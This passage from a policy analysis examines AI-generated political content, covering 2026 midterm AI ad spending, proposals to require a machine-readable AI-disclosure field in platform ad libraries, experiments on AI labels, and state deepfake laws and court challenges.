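The persuasion argument is weakest in the races that the archive was built to study. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect is for general elections, in which most voters can go by party, and is weaker evidence about primaries and nonpartisan local races. Simon and Altay accept in *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their argument, that AI content could have more impact where few other messages circulate. The Biden robocall told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary rather than trying to change their opinion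 of a candidate, and research on persuasion provides little evidence about how well such messages work.

The two sides disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. Simon and Altay themselves write that much better data are needed and that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones, which is close to what Brennen and colleagues concluded. The skeptics have the stronger argument about presidential elections, but nobody has the evidence to settle the question for smaller races, where the archive has a handful of cases.

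### From deception to emotion

In their August 2025 Noema essay, Sanderson and Brennen asked whether researchers had been looking for the wrong thing. The essay describes three criticisms of misinformation research. The definitional criticism is that researchers often can't tell true claims from false ones while the facts are still emerging. For instance, platforms removed posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a theory that intelligence officials now treat as credible. The familiar prevalence and causal criticisms are that people see little false news and that it rarely changes their beliefs. Sanderson and Brennen add that people's beliefs may instead lead them to false news.

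Sanderson and Brennen also argue that focusing on truth misses much of the purpose of false claims. Their main example is Trump's claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. Reporters quickly showed that it was false, but JD Vance, Trump's running mate, defended it by saying he would "create stories" if that was what it took to get the media's attention. They argue that the claim was meant to keep people talking about immigration and to express disgust at it, and that fact-checks could do little about that.

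They take a similar view of the AI images of 2024, agreeing with the journalist Matteo Wong that most of them were "cartoons and agitprop". One example they give is an image of Trump in a prison jumpsuit. Images like this appealed to what people already believed. They could express emotion and mobilize supporters, but the authors say they were hardly the threat to democracy that many experts had predicted.

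The essay is closer to the skeptics than the March article was. In March, Sanderson and his co-authors objected that there was too little data to claim that the public had been "deepfaked by deepfakes." In August, he and Brennen mentioned nearly the same phrase without objecting to it, and tried to explain why the feared effects hadn't happened. They cited no new count of AI content. Their description of the images comes from the same article by Wong that they had used in March.

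The two texts are compatible, since both say that the worst predictions failed and the essay allows that AI content could become more effective. But the essay's argument makes its calm about 2024 harder to justify. If the Springfield claim did harm by stirring people up rather than fooling them, an obviously fake image could do the same, so it isn't reassuring that most AI images fooled nobody. Such mobilization is a real possibility, since most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments came from people who already agreed. None of the trackers measured whether AI images made anyone more likely to vote, donate or volunteer in 2024.

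### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the next national election. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports the October figures in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

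| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October (ads through October 11) | 220 | $137 million | 81% | over 70% |

Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. The true increase is probably smaller. The Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in 2024, but it described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, so it may not have looked as hard before. Some of the growth during 2026 also reflects the group catching up, since its staff had only just begun coding ads in May. Still, 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of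 April, and a change in method is unlikely to explain an increase from thousands of dollars to more than a hundred million.

The Wesleyan Media Project had some of the same problems as the NYU team. It found ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, and it calls its totals an undercount. But it could estimate the spending on each ad, which allows at least a rough comparison with total ad spending. In May, the AI ads it knew of came to about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that sponsors had spent on ads in congressional and governors' races.

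The missing disclaimers also say something about 2024. If advertisers were as quiet about AI then as in October 2026, a search for labels would have missed at least seven in ten AI ads. The real figure would be higher still, because the Wesleyan group used disclaimers to find some of its ads, and so probably overcounts the ones that have them. (This treats a disclaimer in the ad and a platform's label as the same thing, which they aren't quite.)

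Many of the ads showed real people in invented scenes. One from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a made-up speech about God and gender. PolitiFact described a lifelike Talarico in ads from the group Citizens for Sanity. Other ads put Democrats next to polarizing figures from their own party, such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

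Some of this resembles the agitprop of 2024, but a lifelike fake of an opponent, paid for by a Senate campaign, differs from a joke image. A campaign can also buy airtime instead of hoping, as a troll must, that a fake video spreads, which gets around the obstacle that Kapoor and Narayanan thought most important.

None of this shows that the ads worked. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) concludes, in the words of its title, that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The claim about voters may well be right, since political ads usually have little effect, but the election results are weak evidence for it. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and a party can lose heavily for many reasons. To isolate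 the AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads, or test an AI ad against an ordinary one making the same attack.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries about effects that an election result wouldn't reveal. He told Rogelberg that false claims in an ad may influence even voters who can tell it is AI-made, that candidates may spend their time answering fakes instead of presenting their plans, and that some voters may stop believing anything. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects data that AI companies gathered during the campaign to help target future ads at very specific audiences. Tailoring added little in the British chatbot experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that this targeting will make the ads much more persuasive.

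## Access to platform data and rules for AI in campaigns

The most concrete proposal Sanderson has co-written, made with Brennen and colleagues in March 2025, is to add a yes-or-no field for AI use to the data that Google and Meta publish on political ads. Both companies already ask political advertisers whether an ad contains AI-made content. The new field would be machine-readable, so software could filter and count these disclosures.

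### What the field would add

Meta's ad library has more than 18 million US entries, according to Meta (2026). Researchers can already download each political ad's text, who paid for it, and the region, age and gender of the people it reached, along with other fields listed in *Archived Ad*, Meta's technical page for programmers. Views and spending are given only in ranges, such as $100–499 for spending. In May 2026 the page listed no field for AI use, and Meta's *Ad Library API* offered no way to search for it.

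Since January 2024, advertisers who submit political ads through Meta's software have had to add a special code if the ad contains digitally created or altered media, according to Meta's *Ad Creative*. Meta therefore has a usable record of which ads carry the code, and could presumably publish that record.

Google has advertisers tick a box under "Altered or synthetic content". Its downloadable data covers spending and views, according to Google Cloud. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) tells election advertisers to keep ticking the box but mentions no new field in the data. Neither company seems to have adopted the proposal.

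Since June 2026, Meta has used automated detection to add an "AI Info" label to ads, which viewers can reach through the ad's three-dot menu. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* describes a similar menu item, "How this ad was made". Both menus work one ad at a time, so they don't help someone who wants to count thousands of ads.

Suppose researchers download 100,000 political ads from one state, and 2,000 are marked "yes" for AI use (all figures in this example are invented). The researchers would know that advertisers disclosed AI use in 2% of the ads, a share that the AI Political Archive could not provide. If 1,500 of those 2,000 ads cost $100–499 each, their total cost was between $150,000 and about $750,000. The researchers could also compare county races with the race for governor, but they would have to identify each ad's race from its sponsor or text.

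The field would cover only paid ads on platforms that adopted it. Trump's AI images were social media posts, and the fake Biden message was a phone call.

A "yes" would also mean different things on different platforms. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose photorealistic images or video, or realistic audio, that they made or edited with another company's AI tools, but only if the content misrepresents something, for example by showing a real person saying something they never said. The rule doesn't cover a cartoon of an opponent in prison or a script written by a chatbot. Google's rule covers altered content that is "consequential to the claims made in the ad". Since most of the AI images of 2024 were "cartoons and agitprop", a field based on Meta's rule would have missed many of them even if every advertiser had been honest.

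Meta has also changed its definition. The rule used to cover anything "digitally created or altered", including an image faked with ordinary photo-editing software, but now mentions only AI tools. The number of "yes" answers could therefore fall even if campaigns don't change what they do.

### Checking the answers

Many advertisers would leave the field at "no" when it should be "yes". Most of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found in 2026 had no disclaimer. In the 2026 survey reported by FiftyPlusOne, 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic consultants said it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not tell the public.

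An audit could correct the count. In the invented example, 2,000 ads say "yes" and 98,000 say "no". Auditors check 200 random ads from the "yes" group and find that 190 meet the definition. They check 1,000 from the "no" group and find 30 that should have said "yes". The estimated total is

$2{,}000 \times \frac{190}{200} + 98{,}000 \times \frac{30}{1{,}000} = 1{,}900 + 2{,}940 = 4{,}840$

The estimate is more than double the declared number, and it implies that only about 39% of the ads that needed a disclosure had one. Because the sample is small, the number of undisclosed AI ads could plausibly be from about 1,900 to 4,000.

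The auditors' own mistakes could matter as much. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the ads correctly marked "no", about ten of their 30 finds would be false alarms. They could also miss convincing fakes. Testing the auditors on ads of known origin would give a rough estimate of both error rates.

Researchers could do a simpler version of this today by drawing a random sample from Meta's spreadsheet and checking each ad by hand. They would learn more about how common AI ads are from that than from a list of 71 examples. But if only one ad in a thousand used AI, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so the field would be most useful when AI ads are rare. It would also let researchers measure how many advertisers comply.

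### Data from platforms and AI companies

The January 2024 Brookings essay recommends access to much more than ad data, through legislation such as the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media platforms to share data with independent researchers. Sanderson and his co-author noted in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* that the bill had made little progress by November 2023, and it still doesn't appear to be law. The bill also raises a privacy problem, because a person's feed includes posts by other people who never agreed to be in a study.

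The European Union has gone further. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give data to approved researchers. Sanderson's page on the center's site lists comments from 2023 suggesting standards for this access, and others from 2024 calling for secure and standardized sharing. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. But the law concerns risks in Europe, so it won't help researchers much if they want to study a county race in Ohio. In November 2023 it also didn't cover any generative AI company, because none had enough European users, though that may have changed.

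*Beyond Red Teaming* proposes a way to get data from AI companies without a new law. It asks companies to make it easy for users to donate their chat histories to research. Red teaming, or trying to make an AI system misbehave, shows what a chatbot could do but not how ordinary people use it. With donated chats, researchers could also survey the donors and compare what a chatbot told them with what they believe. The chats could show how often voters ask about registration deadlines and get a wrong answer, which the persuasion experiments did not measure.

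People willing to hand over their chats may differ from everyone else in ways that researchers can't measure. The article argues that chats raise fewer privacy concerns than social media feeds because OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of their questions and the answers. This argument seems hasty, because people paste friends' messages and relatives' medical details into chatbots. Those friends and relatives may not want researchers to read that text, even if the user owns it.

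In August 2024, AI companies still gave researchers no data on how people used their systems, according to CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024). The survey organization NORC now collects donated social media and other digital data through a nationally representative US panel, though the members who agree to donate may be less representative than the panel as a whole.

Data portability, the ability to move one's data from one service to another, could make donation easier because users would already have a usable copy from the company. Policymakers usually see portability as a way to increase competition, but two 2024 papers on Sanderson's list argue that it should support research too. European privacy law already gives people a right to portability, but a copy of someone's feed would still contain other people's posts.

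Researchers can also collect data without a company's help by scraping, which means using software to copy what appears on a web page. The law on this is unclear, and researchers in the US still seem to have no general legal protection for it. *Beyond Red Teaming* notes that companies can threaten to sue, as happened to NYU researchers who collected data on Facebook. Scraping is also nearly impossible on phones, where people may use chatbots differently. Sanderson co-wrote a December 2024 working paper on the legal, ethical and scientific problems of scraping.

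### Why data alone can't show cause

The Brookings essay acknowledges that data access would not be enough, because policymakers mostly want to know what online content causes people to do. Suppose a platform's data show that 60% of people who saw a deepfake of a candidate oppose her, compared with 45% of those who didn't see it. The deepfake may still have changed nobody's mind, since her opponents are more likely to follow the accounts that post such things and would have seen it more often anyway.

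In an experiment, the platform could hide the deepfake from a randomly chosen group of users, and researchers could compare how that group and the other users voted. The essay's model is the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study, which changed the feeds of randomly chosen users.

An experiment on votes has to be very large. If voters are evenly split, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

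$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{d^2}$

people. For an effect of half a percentage point (*d* = 0.005), that is about 157,000 people per group. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce the number, but a survey of a few thousand would still be too small. Turnout is easier to study because US voter records show who voted. Either way, researchers would need a platform to run the experiment, and a law that only makes platforms share data wouldn't require that.

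### What labels do to voters

In July 2023, the center sent comments to the White House on the importance of transparent standards for identifying and labeling AI content. Later experiments suggest that labels change what voters think of a candidate more than what they believe.

Brennen, Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. Viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had the disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Harmless uses of AI also hurt candidates. In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker more than the target, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Participants from both parties still preferred labels on any ad that used AI.

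The consultants' association ran its own test with a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. Half of the versions used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and half had a disclaimer. The disclaimer made viewers more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The disclaimer's wording may partly explain this, since it stated that the ad had been manipulated.

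*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-made did not make them less persuasive. Readers cannot tell from such a label whether a message is true.

These results suggest that labels are a weak defense against deception. A campaign that admits to a harmless use of AI loses trust, while a false claim in a labeled message may persuade as much as it would without the label. Campaigns can avoid this loss of trust by hiding their use of AI. That gives advertisers a reason to lie, which would also make the proposed data field less accurate. Platforms could publish the field without showing viewers a label, but voters say they want labels.

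The experiments also put the disclaimer where people would see it. A label inside a three-dot menu probably has less effect, good or bad. Before the election, Brennen and Perault (2024) wrote in *The new political ad machine* that disclaimers and watermarks were unlikely to reduce the risks by much.

### Deepfake laws in court

More than 30 states had passed laws on AI-made media in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. Most require a label that viewers can see or hear. Texas and Maryland ban realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and in Montana and Virginia a candidate can sue over an unauthorized AI imitation. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, which software can read. These tags are similar to the proposed data field, but they would help researchers only if platforms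 kept and published them.

Courts have rejected some of the stricter laws. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates near elections if users reported them (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Later that month Mendez barred the state from enforcing a second law, which banned deceptive AI content in political communications during the 120 days before an election. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025).

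One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California argued that the second law only required a disclaimer on such videos. Mendez replied that a forced disclaimer would "kill the joke", according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers. Mendez also found the law too vague, and broader than necessary because fact-checks and other replies were available. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. Wiley Rein notes that a court has also struck down a Hawaii law, and that neither state had exempted satire.

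Mendez preferred answering false speech with more speech, but according to the Noema essay, that remedy could do little about the Springfield claim. The ruling doesn't settle whether a state could require a data field. A field wouldn't cover the screen or spoil a joke, but it would still force advertisers to make a statement, and a vague definition of AI use could raise the same objections.

### Research money, education and community services

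The Brookings essay also calls for more government funding for research on how AI affects people and society, for instance through the National Science Foundation. It says technical fixes such as watermarking had received far more attention than this research. The politics of funding such work have since become harder. The Noema essay describes how, by August 2025, congressional Republicans were investigating misinformation researchers and Trump had authorized a list of words forbidden in federally funded science.

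The January 2024 essay recommended that agencies invest in tested ways of making people more resistant to misinformation. It described two as promising: preparing people before they meet a false claim, and "lateral reading", which means checking how credible a source is. Nineteen months later, Sanderson and Brennen wrote in Noema that neither fact-checking nor preparing people in advance would bring about "a healthier civic culture". Both essays can be right, since a method can help individuals without fixing a whole political culture, but the second is clearly less hopeful.

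The later essay argues for answering people's questions before a falsehood reaches them. In 2023, researchers at Brown University worked with a Spanish-language fact-checking site and a Miami communications agency on a WhatsApp group for Hispanic communities in South Florida. People asked practical questions, such as how to get a mammogram with too little insurance. A similar service could tell voters where and when to vote. The essay doesn't measure the project's effects, so there is less evidence for this approach than for the ones it would replace.

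The essay also recommends middleware, third-party software that lets users decide how a platform selects the posts they see. For example, a user could choose a feed that favors reliable news. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman sued Meta to win legal protection for such tools. But people who already seek out false stories are unlikely to choose a feed that hides those stories, and some would use middleware to see more of them. The 2020 experiments also give little reason to expect that changing a feed would change many people's politics.

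### State laws or a federal rule

Brennen and colleagues expected no comprehensive federal technology law for several years, so they suggested that states create public archives of digital political ads or require platforms to disclose AI use in machine-readable form. A state archive would not depend on a company's willingness to maintain one. Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, and Indicator reported that Google deleted its entire archive of earlier ones without warning. But the companies stopped because an EU law required more disclosure, so a demanding state law could also lead platforms to refuse political ads. Meta already refuses ads about state and local elections in Washington State.

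Congress could also stop states from acting. In a May 2025 Washington Post article, *A dangerous plan to ‘win’ the AI race is circulating*, Brennen and Sanderson (2025) argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. They warned that it would undermine states' ability to fill the gap in AI rules.

Supporters said a pause on state AI laws would prevent conflicting rules and give Congress time to write a national law, an argument set out in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* lists bans on AI images of politicians among the laws it says unfairly single out AI, and favors enforcing existing general laws instead.

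The newsletter AI Frontiers replied that there was no clear case in which a company couldn't obey two states' AI laws at once. It also objected that the proposal would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a blanket override of state laws was probably unnecessary for now, but that some federal rules made sense, possibly including rules on transparency.

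The patchwork argument is weaker for election ads than for AI models. A company usually releases a model nationwide, while an ad in a governor's race targets one state. A single federal definition of AI use might still help researchers compare states.

The 2025 proposal failed. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and that attempt failed too. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Election-deepfake laws would probably remain in force, since they regulate how people use AI, not how companies build it.

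A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft was likely to pass before the midterms, given the outlook in News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in November, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).
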